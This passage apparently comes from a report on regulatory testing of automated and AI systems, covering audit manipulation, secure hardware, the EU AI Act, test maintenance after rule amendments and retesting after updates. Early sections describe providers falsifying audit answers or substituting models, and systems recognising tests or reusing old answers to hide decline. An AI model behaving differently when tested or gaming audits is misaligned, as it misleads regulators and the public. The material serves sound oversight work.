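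*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that uses one model for the regulator and another for customers. The regulator has some idea of what honest answers look like, for instance from a public set of past loan decisions, and suspects cheating when the provider's answers differ too much from it. The paper proves that this check fails if the provider knows what the regulator will compare the answers with. Some set of answers must be both fair and believable, since otherwise the regulator could condemn the provider without an audit. The provider can find such a set and submit it. The regulator therefore needs reference data that the provider has not seen, such as real decisions collected from customers.

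A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass a test. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the approval rates of men and women, and the regulator submits 200 applications from each to a bank. The bank's model would approve 120 men and 108 women, a gap of 6 points. If the bank changes two of the women's refusals to approvals, the gap falls to 5 points and the bank passes.

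To catch this, the regulator can include applications for which it already knows the bank's real decision. If 50 of the 400 are known cases and the bank cannot recognise them, the chance that at least one of the two changes falls on a known case is only about 22%.

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose hiding from the provider which answers the regulator checks. The two first agree on a large set of questions, say 2,000. The provider answers them all and sends a cryptographic code that commits it to those answers. The regulator then retrieves 400 of them using private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which ones. A cheating provider has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely that one of them is a known case.

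In simulations with data on credit, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The simulations may overstate the benefit, because they assume a cheat makes enough changes to pass with 80% probability, and a careful one might need fewer. When one of the compared groups made up only 8% of the data, detection remained unlikely even with 50 known cases.

The provider still knows that an audit is taking place and could answer all 2,000 questions with a special model. Only the known cases connect the audit to the service that customers receive. An authority should therefore also run a random sample of its tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those from the dedicated test interface. If the system often fails tests through customer accounts that it passed through the test interface, the authority would have good grounds for an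 inspection.

### Secure hardware and repeated examinations

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove which software is running inside it. The processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the program and weights, a short code that changes if any part of them changes. A regulator can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the approved version.

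Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed a small language model. The protected system produced text about 3% more slowly overall when handling 64 requests at a time, and 15% more slowly when handling one. They consider this the most robust defence against substitution, but it depends on the provider's cooperation and on trust in the chip's manufacturer. The proof also covers only the machine that produced it, so a provider could still send some customers' requests to another machine unless the customers' own software checks the proof each time.

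*Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFAIR, a design that combines protected hardware with repeated testing. Before deployment, the authority tests the system and scores how correctly, fairly, efficiently and robustly it works. After deployment, SFAIR automatically repeats the test and checks that the system still matches its earlier score. The authority can add further properties to the test as the rules change.

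Several of SFAIR's protections are meant to stop a system or its provider from recognising a test. SFAIR chooses inputs and times at random and masks the test inputs so that they reveal less. This also makes it harder for a system to hide a decline by reusing answers from an earlier test. Encryption protects the communication, and the software runs on AMD processors with a protected area.

Elahi and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on an open-source system, where nobody had a commercial reason to resist. Overall scores can also hide new failures, as with the language-model updates that Sheng and Lu studied. A regulator using SFAIR should therefore keep the result of each test as well as the overall score.

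### What the EU AI Act allows

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives national authorities full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data its provider used to train and test it. They can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess conformity and if checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. An authority that expects to need the code should therefore record which tests it has tried and which questions they left unanswered.

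For general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, Article 92 allows the European Commission to do its own evaluation when the provider's documents do not show whether a model complies. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under the original timetable, these powers were due to start in August 2026.

The Act also requires every member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which a provider can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The deadline, originally August 2026, is now August 2027, according to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026). The idea comes from finance, where the UK's regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016. More than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s,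 according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

Taking part in a sandbox is voluntary. Some providers want only legal advice, while others also want technical tests. At the end, the provider receives an exit report, which can support a later audit but does not replace the formal conformity assessment. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) envisages using the same technical set-up for sandboxes, providers' own assessments and assessments by outside bodies, so the tests may be reusable.

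The 2026 paper by Buscemi and colleagues lists 11 requirements for the software that runs such tests. It must accept tests from many sources and store the results in a common format, so that authorities can compare cases. It must keep a log that reveals any later tampering. It must limit what each party can see, because the provider should not read the authority's deliberations and the authority may have no right to some details of the model. It must also be able to run on the provider's premises, since a hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send patient data elsewhere.

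None of the existing tools the team reviewed meets every requirement on the list. The team's own open-source tool has had an early pilot in a live sandbox, where it combined and reported results and contributed to an official exit report. The team rates it as only partly meeting three requirements, including the tamper-evident log and cybersecurity, because these also depend on the computers it runs on.

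Running the tests on the provider's premises protects confidential data, but it leaves the provider in control of the machine. With a tamper-evident log, the authority can check that nobody altered the results afterwards, but not that the provider loaded the right model. The provider may also retrain the system between the sandbox and the launch, so that the exit report describes a different system from the one customers use. If the authority takes a fingerprint of the weights during the tests and puts it in the exit report, an inspector can later compare it with the fingerprint of the deployed copy.

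## Updating the tests when a rule is amended

After an amendment, a test body has to find the tests that depend on the changed clauses and leave the rest as they are, so that results for the unchanged clauses stay comparable.

### From the new text to the affected tests

The work has five steps:

1. Put the old and new texts side by side and mark every difference.
2. Classify each difference by what it does to the duty.
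3. Use the traceability table to find the tests that depend on the changed clauses.
4. Keep, re-score, rewrite or retire each of these tests, and add tests for new duties. Re-scoring means applying a new pass criterion to behaviour that is already on record.
5. Check that the active suite still covers every requirement.

The first step is awkward because amending acts mostly consist of instructions, such as an order to replace point 2 with new wording. Someone has to apply these to get a complete text, though EUR-Lex publishes consolidated versions of EU laws. A word-by-word comparison then finds every edit, but it can miss changes in meaning. A clause whose wording stays the same may use a term that another clause now defines differently, or refer to a separate law that has changed. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully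 automated vehicles, takes its parameters for changing lanes from UN Regulation 157, so a test body has to track changes to that regulation too.

| Kind of change | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A speed limit falls from 30 to 20 km/h | Keep the test input, change the pass criterion and re-score old recordings |
| Scope | A rule for cars now also covers vans | Keep the tests and run them on vans |
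| New duty | The car must refuse to start with someone inside | Add a test |
| Repeal | A hand-over procedure disappears | Retire the tests that need it, and check what else they covered |
| New interpretation | A court decides that "undue delay" begins after 20 seconds, where testers had assumed 30 | Treat it as a change of threshold, and record the ruling beside the clause |

How testers should respond to a new threshold also depends on whether it goes up or down. If the speed limit rose to 50 km/h, they would need a longer aisle, because they cannot check that a car respects the limit if it has no room to reach that speed. New interpretations of a rule are the easiest changes to miss, because the text stays the same and comparing versions will not reveal them.

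### Corrective and progressive testing

Software testers distinguish two kinds of regression testing, following *Insights into regression testing* (Leung and White, 1989). In corrective regression testing, the program changes but its specification does not, so the old tests keep their expected results. In progressive regression testing, the specification changes as well. A rule amendment calls for progressive regression testing, even if the product stays the same.

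Leung and White also sorted tests into five classes, which Yoo and Harman summarise:

- **Reusable** tests run only unchanged parts of the program. Testers can skip them this time but should keep them.
- **Retestable** tests run parts that have changed, so testers must run them again.
- **Obsolete** tests have an expected result that is no longer correct, no longer test what they were designed to test, or no longer add to the coverage of the code.
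- **New-structural** tests are written to cover changed code.
- **New-specification** tests are written to cover changes in the specification.

A regulator with black-box access cannot tell which code a test runs, so it cannot identify retestable tests or write new-structural ones. It can apply the other three classes by looking at clauses instead of code. But "obsolete" is too broad a class for a regulator, because it covers both tests that nobody can run any more and tests that only need a new number in the pass criterion.

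Yoo and Harman found that later research on selecting and reusing tests dealt largely with corrective testing. Leung and White had also designed their retest strategy for corrective testing. Progressive testing usually needs new tests, which researchers have mostly left to the separate field of test generation. A regulator should therefore be careful with published figures on how much work test selection saves, since most were calculated on the assumption that the rules stayed the same.

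### Amending the parking suite

Suppose lawmakers make three changes to the invented parking regulation. They lower the speed limit in r6 from 30 to 20 km/h. They repeal r4, the hand-over procedure, because drivers now send the car off with a phone app, and manufacturers remove the old function. They add r7, which forbids the car to start a trip while anyone is inside. The test body writes t6 to test r7. Testers strap a dummy into the back seat, request a trip and check that the car stays where it is.

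| Requirement | Change | Tests before | Tests after |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: stop before an object | None | t1, t2 | t1 |
| r2: drive on within 30 seconds | None | t1, t3 | t1, t3 |
| r3: headlights in the dark | None | t1, t4 | t1, t4 |
| r4: hand-over procedure | Repealed | t2 | None needed |
| r5: alert the operator | None | t3, t5 | t3, t5 |
| r6: speed limit | 30 km/h becomes 20 km/h | t4 | t4, with a new pass criterion |
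| r7: refuse to start with someone inside | New | None | t6 |

Tests t1, t3 and t5 are reusable in Leung and White's sense, and t6 is a new-specification test. Both t2 and t4 count as obsolete, but t4 can keep its input (the drive down a long, empty, unlit aisle) and needs only a new pass criterion. Test t2 begins with a hand-over, so nobody can run it on a car that no longer has that function.

Before the amendment, the active suite was t2, t3 and t4, the smallest that covered everything. Without t2, the suite has no test for r1, which concerns stopping before an object. The lawmakers did not change r1, so a test body that checked only the changed clauses would miss the gap. To find it, the body has to check the whole table, and it then has to bring t1 back from the pool.

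The new minimum is four tests: t1, t3, t4 and t6. Test t5 could replace t3, but t3 is the better choice because it has a history of results and also checks r2.

Changing the tests makes the results for r1 hard to compare over time. Cars used to have to stop for a dummy at a brightly lit drop-off point, and now they must stop for one on an unlit level. If fewer cars pass next year, the harder test may be the reason. The test body can measure this effect by running t1 and t2 on the same few cars before the amendment takes effect, while t2 still works. It could also rewrite t2 so that the trip starts from the app, and keep it as a fifth test for stopping in good light.

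The old version of t2 should stay in the pool, because an authority may still have to extend approvals under the earlier rules. For the same reason, the traceability table should keep its old rows alongside those for the new version.

The test body can avoid some of this work by writing its tests in general terms. *Regression Testing*, a textbook chapter, warns that even adding a field to a data structure can invalidate old tests. It recommends test software that interprets a general specification of each test instead of relying on fixed data. The specification for t4 could be that the car's top speed must not exceed the limit in clause 4.5, with the limit stored once for each version of the rules. The amendment would then change one number. Likewise, t2 would have stayed valid after the repeal if it had specified only "start a trip in good light with a dummy ten metres ahead".

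### Re-scoring old recordings

Testers recorded each car's speed during t4, so the test body can compare those speeds with the new limit without repeating any drives. Suppose five approved cars reached 18, 19, 22, 27 and 29 km/h. All five passed under the old limit, but only the first two pass under the new one, so the other three need new software.

Since the limit became stricter, any car that failed before would fail again, so only the cars that passed need rechecking. If the limit had become looser, only the cars that failed would need rechecking.

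Whether re-scoring works depends on what the testers kept:

| Amendment | What the testers kept | Can they re-score? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit falls from 30 to 20 km/h | Speed throughout the drive | Yes |
| Speed limit falls from 30 to 20 km/h | Only the word "pass" | No |
| Time to drive on falls from 30 to 20 seconds | The moment the car moved off | Yes |
| Time to drive on rises from 30 to 60 seconds | A recording that ends after 30 seconds | Only for cars that had already moved off |
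| The dummy must be the size of a toddler, not a ten-year-old | Video and speed | No, because the car never met the smaller dummy |

It is therefore worth recording more data than the current criterion needs, since storage costs little compared with track time. It also helps to let a test continue for a while after the result is clear. A re-scored result still applies only to the software version that made the original drive, so the three cars that were too fast will have to drive again once their makers have changed the software.

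Re-scored runs can support a claim about a failure rate just as new runs can, provided that nobody used those runs to choose the new threshold. If lawmakers set the limit at 22 km/h because nearly all the recorded cars stayed below it, the recordings will probably make those cars look slightly better than fresh drives would.

A chatbot's replies are even easier to re-score if the regulator has stored the full questions and answers. Suppose health authorities lower the maximum daily dose of a painkiller from 4 grams to 3. Every stored reply that recommends 4 grams becomes a failure under the new criterion. The regulator can use these failures to identify which providers have to change their chatbots, but not as evidence of past violations, since 4 grams was the right answer at the time. If an AI model judges the replies, the regulator should use the same version of that model to mark them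 under both criteria. Otherwise a change in the judge could look like an effect of the amendment.

### Matching old tests to a new specification

Microsoft has dealt with a similar problem on a large scale. It publishes documents that describe its protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange messages, for example when sharing files. Its engineers test whether these documents match the software. The software has often been in use for years, so a failed test usually means that the document is wrong. The engineers then correct the document and have to update the tests to match it, even though the software has not changed.

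Testers of protocol software used to generate and run a complete new set of tests after every correction. *Assuring the model evolution of protocol software specifications by regression testing* (Jiang, Tse and colleagues, 2011) describes a method called RETORT that reuses the old tests where it can.

Engineers first write the specification as a small program, from which a tool draws a graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, and each arrow is an action by the tester or a response by the system. A test is a path through the graph, with branches where the system may respond in several ways. After the specification changes, RETORT tries to follow each old test through the new graph:

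1. Where the tester acts, the new graph must contain the same action.
2. Where the system responds, the new graph must contain exactly the same set of possible responses. If the specification now allows an extra response, the old test could wrongly fail a system that gives it.
3. If the test reaches a permitted end state, it is reusable. Otherwise it is obsolete.
4. RETORT then finds the arrows that no reusable test covers and generates new tests for those alone.

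In a small example with nine tests, a change to one setting made one test obsolete. Generating and running a full new set took 42 minutes. RETORT kept the other eight tests, replaced the obsolete one and ran only the replacement, which took 5 minutes in total.

Jiang and colleagues then tried the method on real revisions of four protocols. Each time below is the total for all of a protocol's test suites.

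| Protocol | Old tests still usable, on average | Minutes to generate and run everything | Minutes with RETORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network browsing | 66% | 580 | 271 |
| Cluster management | 52% | 1,549 | 666 |
| Component administration | 48% | 820 | 320 |
| Resource management | 33% | 1,296 | 709 |

Almost all the time saved came from not running the reusable tests. For network browsing, this accounted for 303 of the 308 minutes saved. The final suites covered the same share of requirements as the originals to within 0.5%. The study did not measure how many faults the updated suites would find.

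The way engineers wrote a change also affected how many tests survived. In one case, a server now had to accept two successive requests to create the same file. An engineer added the second request to the end of a long sequence that also wrote and read a large file. The old test for that sequence became obsolete because it stopped before the new end state. Adding the request as a separate branch would have preserved the old test and required only one short new one. A test body can apply the same approach by giving each new duty its own test. In the parking suite, for instance, the dummy on the back seat should have its own test instead of being added as an extra step in t3.

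RETORT would not transfer easily to learned systems. It needs a formal model of every permitted action and response, and nobody can list all the acceptable replies to a question about medicines or all the camera images of a car park. It also compares labels exactly, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording would not match. Skipping the reusable tests is safe only if the product has not changed and earlier runs established how it behaves. A regulator can at least borrow RETORT's order of work by checking each old test against the new rules first and writing new tests only for what remains uncovered.

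### The European parking amendment of 2026

The EU's rules on automated valet parking changed in much the same way as the invented ones. The 2022 regulation had a single paragraph of test parameters for parking. It referred to general scenarios for turning, emergencies and, where relevant, joining a motorway. It allowed adjustments for low speeds and poor visibility, and called for special attention to children and prams. The European Commission's amendment took effect on 24 March 2026 and added an annex on parking, including the seventeen scenarios.

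| Change in the 2026 amendment | Kind | Consequence for tests |
|---|---|---|
| The rules no longer cover only cars with a driver's seat in predefined parking facilities | Scope | Run existing tests on more vehicles and in more places |
| Parking systems may not exceed 30 km/h | New duty | Check old speed recordings |
| The car must avoid all collisions in its direction of driving | Threshold | Re-score emergency tests |
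| The car must give way when it leaves a parking space | New scenario | Reuse a test for giving way, or add one |
| New wording for terms such as "operational function" | Interpretation | Check any pass criterion that uses the term |
| Safety arrangements must cover every organisation involved, not only suppliers | New duty | None, since auditors check this from documents |

The collision rule matters most to testers. The 2022 text allowed some collisions. If a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, the car had to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a car driving at 25 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 5 km/h and still meet the requirement. If another vehicle cut in, the car had to avoid a collision only when the time to collision was above a threshold, which was 0.71 seconds for a speed difference of 20 km/h. The amendment removes both exceptions for parking systems.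 A test body that recorded impact speeds and times can identify the affected results without rerunning the tests, although it would have to allow for any adjustments it made to the old parameters for parking.

The new annex applies in addition to the general requirements, so few old tests become useless, and some may also work for the new scenarios. Since 2022, authorities have had to check how a system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, and the annex now lists a test in which testers disconnect a sensor. A test body that already has such a test should enter it in the traceability table before writing another. This fits the 2022 regulation, under which a manufacturer can get a separate approval for the software on new cars, for instance because the rules have changed, and the parties should avoid duplicate tests where possible.

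The pass criteria need more work. Under the 2022 text, they were supposed to follow from the requirements and scenarios, but the amendment leaves them to the approval authority. An authority could therefore tighten its criterion for a parking test without any change in EU law. To keep results comparable, it should number each version of its criteria and record that number alongside the version of the regulation. It should also record which scenarios a car was tested in, because the manufacturer selects the relevant ones based on where the system operates.

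The annex also contains what looks like a drafting error. Point 4.1.3 requires the manufacturer to specify a maximum speed "in accordance with point 6.1". But point 6.1 is about stopping the car safely after misuse or damage, and the speed limit is in point 2.3. A person who knows the subject will see what the drafters meant, but a program that followed the reference would connect tests of safe distance to the wrong duty.

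### Rules as data

A test body can store its traceability table and pass criteria as structured data, which software can check for gaps. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source tool for this. The tool's library includes clauses from the EU AI Act and several safety standards. It collects results from ordinary test programs and reports which clauses those results support. Most operations took less than 0.4 seconds with 10,000 artificial requirements, so the number of requirements is unlikely to be a problem for a regulator.

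Each link in VNVSPEC names the edition of the law or standard it refers to, so a later edition cannot silently change what an old result means. But a person still has to notice the new edition, and VNVSPEC does not mark the links that an amendment may have broken. Two older tools, Doorstop and OpenFastTrace, can flag outdated links. In Doorstop, changing an item marks the links that depend on it as suspect. For the parking suite, a change to clause 4.5 would put a warning beside t4. After an amendment, a regulator would probably find such warnings more useful than any other feature.

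Another weakness is that evidence in VNVSPEC never expires, so a pass from an earlier hardware test can remain in the reports after it has become outdated. To prevent this, a regulator could accept a result only if it is labelled with the current version of the clause or someone has re-scored it.

Structured data works well for a speed limit, which is a number with a unit. For a phrase such as "undue delay", the database can store only the test body's interpretation, and the entry should be labelled as an interpretation.

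### Drafting tests with language models

Language models can turn legal text into draft tests, but the results depend heavily on how much guidance they get. In *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026) built a system called RAFT and tried it on the trading rules of six stock exchanges. Three language models each list the basic concepts in the field, and RAFT keeps those that at least two of them name. The models also work out a fixed "if … then" format for requirements and a set of conditions that make a requirement testable. RAFT then translates each rule into this format, filters out rules that nobody could test as written, and generates tests from the rest.

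Xue and colleagues compared the drafts with tests that financial firms use. F1 combines precision, the share of drafted tests that match a real one, and recall, the share of real tests that the drafts include.

| Who wrote the tests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| RAFT | 90.6% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| The same language models with direct instructions | 16.4% | 38.1% | 21.9% |

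Of every 1,000 tests drafted by RAFT, about 94 would match no real test, and RAFT would miss about 68 of every 1,000 real tests. Some of the unmatched drafts may be good tests that the firms had not thought of, so the true error rate could be lower. Generating the tests and having experts correct them took 2.5 hours, compared with 5.7 hours when experts did all the work.

RAFT scored 92.7% on three sets of road traffic rules, from New Jersey, China and Cambodia, and 94.3% on two standards for connecting power plants to the grid. These results are encouraging for vehicle authorities, but traffic rules are written for drivers. A match with an existing test also doesn't prove that the test would catch a faulty car. Xue and colleagues still consider expert review necessary, especially for safety-critical or legally sensitive rules.

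In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran drafted tests on a real car. Their example was a system that detects a child left alone in a parked vehicle, warns the driver and, if nobody responds, takes measures such as adjusting the air conditioning. Language models turned 32 of 36 written requirements (89%) into scenarios that ran without changes. The other four needed corrections, mostly because the requirements were vague about unusual cases or used "or" without listing all the options.

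Later steps were less reliable. The models had to choose the vehicle signals, such as cabin temperature, that each test should read or set. One model found all four correct signals when given a shortlist of 16, but when given the full list of 982 it found only two and added four wrong ones. When a single test had to cover three requirements, only one of three models wrote a correct script within three attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but these results support giving each requirement its own short test.

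Review took 1 to 5 minutes per requirement, 1 to 3 minutes per scenario for the signals, and 5 to 20 minutes per scenario for the code and pass criteria. A scenario that runs can still have the wrong pass criterion, which Zyberaj and colleagues call a key risk. For example, a draft of t4 might drive the car down the right aisle but compare its speed with the old limit. The study did not measure how many faults the drafted tests would find.

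Before using drafted criteria on a new car, a test body can check them against its stored recordings. The new criterion for t4 should pass the car that reached 19 km/h and fail the one that reached 22 km/h. If it passes both, the draft is wrong. Where no suitable recording exists, testers can edit one, for instance by adding 10 km/h to every speed. A person should still compare each number in the criteria with the legal text and approve any interpretation, such as how many seconds count as undue delay.

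After an amendment, the models should draft tests only for the changed clauses. If they rewrite the whole suite, they will probably reword the tests for unchanged clauses too, as Microsoft's older method often did when it regenerated everything. The test body could then no longer compare new results with earlier ones for those clauses.

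## What to retest after a software or model update

When a product changes but the rules do not, the tests should stay the same, and the test body only has to decide which ones to rerun. Before that, someone has to notice that the update could affect compliance. A carmaker may send out dozens of updates a year, most of them to things like the music player, and no authority wants to examine them all.

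### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicles whose makers can update the software. Each maker must have a set of company procedures called a software update management system. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the agency audits these procedures and interviews the people involved, which is very different from its work under conventional regulations. A maker that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

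The procedures must include an assessment of every update. Where an update adds or alters functions, the maker has to consider three questions:

- Does the information in the approval file need to change?
- Do the existing test results no longer cover the vehicle?
- Will a changed function affect the vehicle's type approval?

Whether anyone retests the car depends on the second question, but the regulation gives no method for answering it. The maker has to judge how far a test result extends.

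Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original English text, also lists a procedure for finding other systems that depend on the updated one. Suppose an update gives a parking car a more detailed map display. If the display shares a processor with the pedestrian detector, it might slow the detector down. A maker that considered only the update's purpose would miss this.

For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved requirement, and whether the maker asked an authority for approval. The authority can request these records. Each year, it could pick a few updates for which the maker did not seek approval and run some tests on the updated cars itself. If a car fails a test it used to pass, that suggests the update made the car worse and the maker was wrong not to seek approval.

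The regulation requires the maker to compare the updated car with the car as approved, and the same comparison is right for tests. If an authority allows the pass rate to drop by half a percentage point after each update, but compares each version only with the previous one, twelve monthly updates could lower the rate by six points without breaking the rule.

### What a software identification number shows

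Regulation 156 links software to approvals through the RXSWIN, an identification number in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, the R79SWIN identifies all the software relevant to a car's steering approval. An inspector can read this number through the car's diagnostic port, or the software versions if the maker has declared those to the authority instead.

A car's software identification number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number can run different software if the maker concluded that the difference did not affect the approval. To find out what software a car was running, an authority needs the maker's register, which lists the software versions behind each number along with data such as checksums (short codes that reveal any alteration). A test body should record the versions and checksums with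 each result, because the software can change after the test without the identification number changing.

In the original regulation, some of these duties applied only to vehicle types that used an RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes the 01 series of amendments as an update to the provisions on these numbers. The amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). A working-group note summarised in *UN R156* interprets the new rules as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses when it updates cars already registered, except for systems the maker does not plan to update.

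GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* would help test bodies more directly by requiring makers to tell the technical service which hardware and software influence a system's performance. This information would accompany the test reports. The proposal covers thirteen regulations, including those on brakes, steering and automated lane keeping.

Divided responsibility is another problem. GlobalAutoRegs records a case reported by Germany in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's update procedures and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. The authority that approved the vehicle would have to rely on the manufacturer's judgement about updates without having examined how the manufacturer reaches it.

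### Updates to driver assistance systems

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies this process to systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The maker must have a software identification number (R171SWIN) and comply with Regulation 156. When the maker reports a modification, the authority has much the same choices as under Regulation 157, from revising the file to requiring a new approval.

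Under the regulation, production does not count as finally discontinued while the maker still intends to seek approvals for software updates to registered cars, even if the factory has stopped making them. A test body may therefore need to keep its tests, and perhaps a car to run them on, after the model is no longer on sale.

Makers must report at least once a year on how the system performs in use. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must distinguish between the versions. Otherwise, the annual average could hide a month of poor performance after an update.

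The wording of Regulation 171 also helps in choosing what to retest. It uses "the system shall" for requirements that a system should always meet, including in every relevant test, so a single confirmed failure after an update is enough to show a problem. It uses "shall aim to" for requirements that circumstances may prevent the system from meeting, so the test body needs to compare failure rates before and after the update. It uses "shall be designed to" where an assessor can judge the design more easily than the performance, so reviewing the design changes may add more than rerunning track tests.

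### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

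Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it for new models of scanner. The plan might require the retrained program to find at least 95% of bleeds in a specified set of scans, with no decline on the old scanners. If the FDA accepts the plan and a later version passes, the maker can release that version without a new application. If the maker wants the program to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change, so the maker has to judge whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply again if it could.

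The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

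| Regime | Who judges the change first | On what evidence | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle regulations | The carmaker, using audited procedures | Its own assessment of the update and its test results | When the maker reports a modification |
| FDA change plan | The FDA in advance for planned changes, the maker for others | Tests and pass marks set out in the plan | None for changes that follow the plan |
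| EU AI Act | The provider | The first assessment and its technical documentation | Only for systems that an outside body has to assess |

All three regimes rely on developers to recognise important changes that nobody planned for. Under the FDA's approach, the maker commits to a pass mark before it sees the new version's results, so it can't later decide that a small decline is acceptable. But a plan can set tests only for the effects its writers foresee, and retraining often has others. An authority could partly fill this gap by requiring a short set of tests after every update, even those the developer considers unimportant.

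### Rerun everything or select?

Leung and White proposed a simple rule for this decision in 1991. Selecting tests is worthwhile if the analysis and the selected tests together cost less than running everything:

cost of selecting + cost of running the selected tests < cost of running all the tests

The parking scenario has 32 pairwise arrangements with ten drives each. At 15 minutes per drive, all 320 drives take 80 hours. If engineers spend 20 hours studying an update and conclude that only 12 arrangements need retesting, those drives take another 30 hours. The total is then 50 hours, 30 fewer than retesting every arrangement.

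The rule leaves out the cost of missing a fault. Suppose fixing a fault in released cars costs as much as 2,000 hours of testing. Saving 30 hours is then worthwhile only if the selected tests have less than a 1.5% chance of missing a fault that the full suite would have caught. The reduced suites in the study by Shi and colleagues missed at least 21% of failed builds. If one update in ten breaks something and selection misses faults at that rate, the chance is 2.1% per update, and the expected loss of 42 hours is more than the 30 hours saved.

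When a test misses a fault, the people the car might hit and the maker that has to recall it bear most of the loss, not the test body. An authority that considered only its own testing costs would therefore retest too little. It should first set the greatest acceptable chance of missing a fault and then look for the cheapest way to stay below it.

### Choosing tests without seeing the code

For conventional software, testers can compare the old and new code and rerun every test that runs changed code. If the program is deterministic and its environment is the same, any other test must give the same result as before, which is a strong reason to skip it.

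The method doesn't help with a retrained network, because every test uses the changed weights and so every test is selected. If the code that runs the network hasn't changed, comparing the code alone would select no tests.

A regulator can't compare a closed system's code before and after an update, and even the company that sells the product may not be able to. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that a language-model provider may release a new version, or someone may update the documents a chatbot uses to look up answers. Either change can alter the chatbot's behaviour without changing the code of the product around it.

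Black-box selection relies on information other than the code, such as the developer's description of the update, past failures, the conditions in each test, and how the earlier version behaved. It need not be much worse than selection that uses the code. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Hénard and colleagues in which black-box methods for ordering tests could compete with methods based on code coverage.

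Early work on self-driving cars focused mainly on the driving situation. In 2021, Birchler and colleagues trained programs to predict from the shape of a road whether a simulated car would fail, so that testers could skip the roads it would probably handle. In 2022, Deng and colleagues shortened recordings of drives by cutting repetitive scenes, such as long stretches in the same motorway lane. They removed about a third of the material and still found almost all the faults they had planted. Neither method used data on how close the approved version had come to failing each test.

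### Testing the narrowest passes first

Bombarda and colleagues use that information. They simulated seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. The vehicles had adaptive cruise control, which had to keep at least 20 metres from the vehicle in front, and lane keeping, which had to stay within a metre of the centre of the lane. The original software passed all 224 resulting tests.

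A car that keeps 25 metres away passes with a margin of 5, and one that keeps 50 metres away passes with a margin of 30. The method, called CRISP, calculates these margins once, before any update. It then uses them in two ways:

1. To put the tests in order, it starts with the narrowest pass.
2. To leave tests out, it compares the margins of all seven vehicles in the same scenario. If they differ by no more than a chosen threshold, it tests only the vehicle with the narrowest margin, which stands in for the others. If they differ by more, it tests every vehicle.

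On the Pacific Coast Highway, for example, the margins differed by only 0.94, so with a threshold of 5 the pickup truck represented all seven vehicles.

Bombarda and colleagues then tried five updates that each made the software worse. The table shows how many tests failed, how many tests it took to find the first failure, and how many failing tests the method missed when the threshold was set to save the most time.

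| Update | Failing tests | Tests to first failure, narrowest margin first | Tests to first failure, random order | Failing tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Cruise control follows at 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 4.8 | 6 |
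| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Lane keeping sees bends as a tenth as sharp | 7 of 91 | 1 | 13.2 | 0 |

At this setting, the method saved about 4 of the 15 hours needed to rerun the cruise-control tests, and 3 of the 9.5 hours for lane keeping. On average it found 78.8% of the failing tests. With a lower threshold, it found every failure after the two cruise-control updates and still saved time, but Bombarda and colleagues found no threshold that did both for lane keeping.

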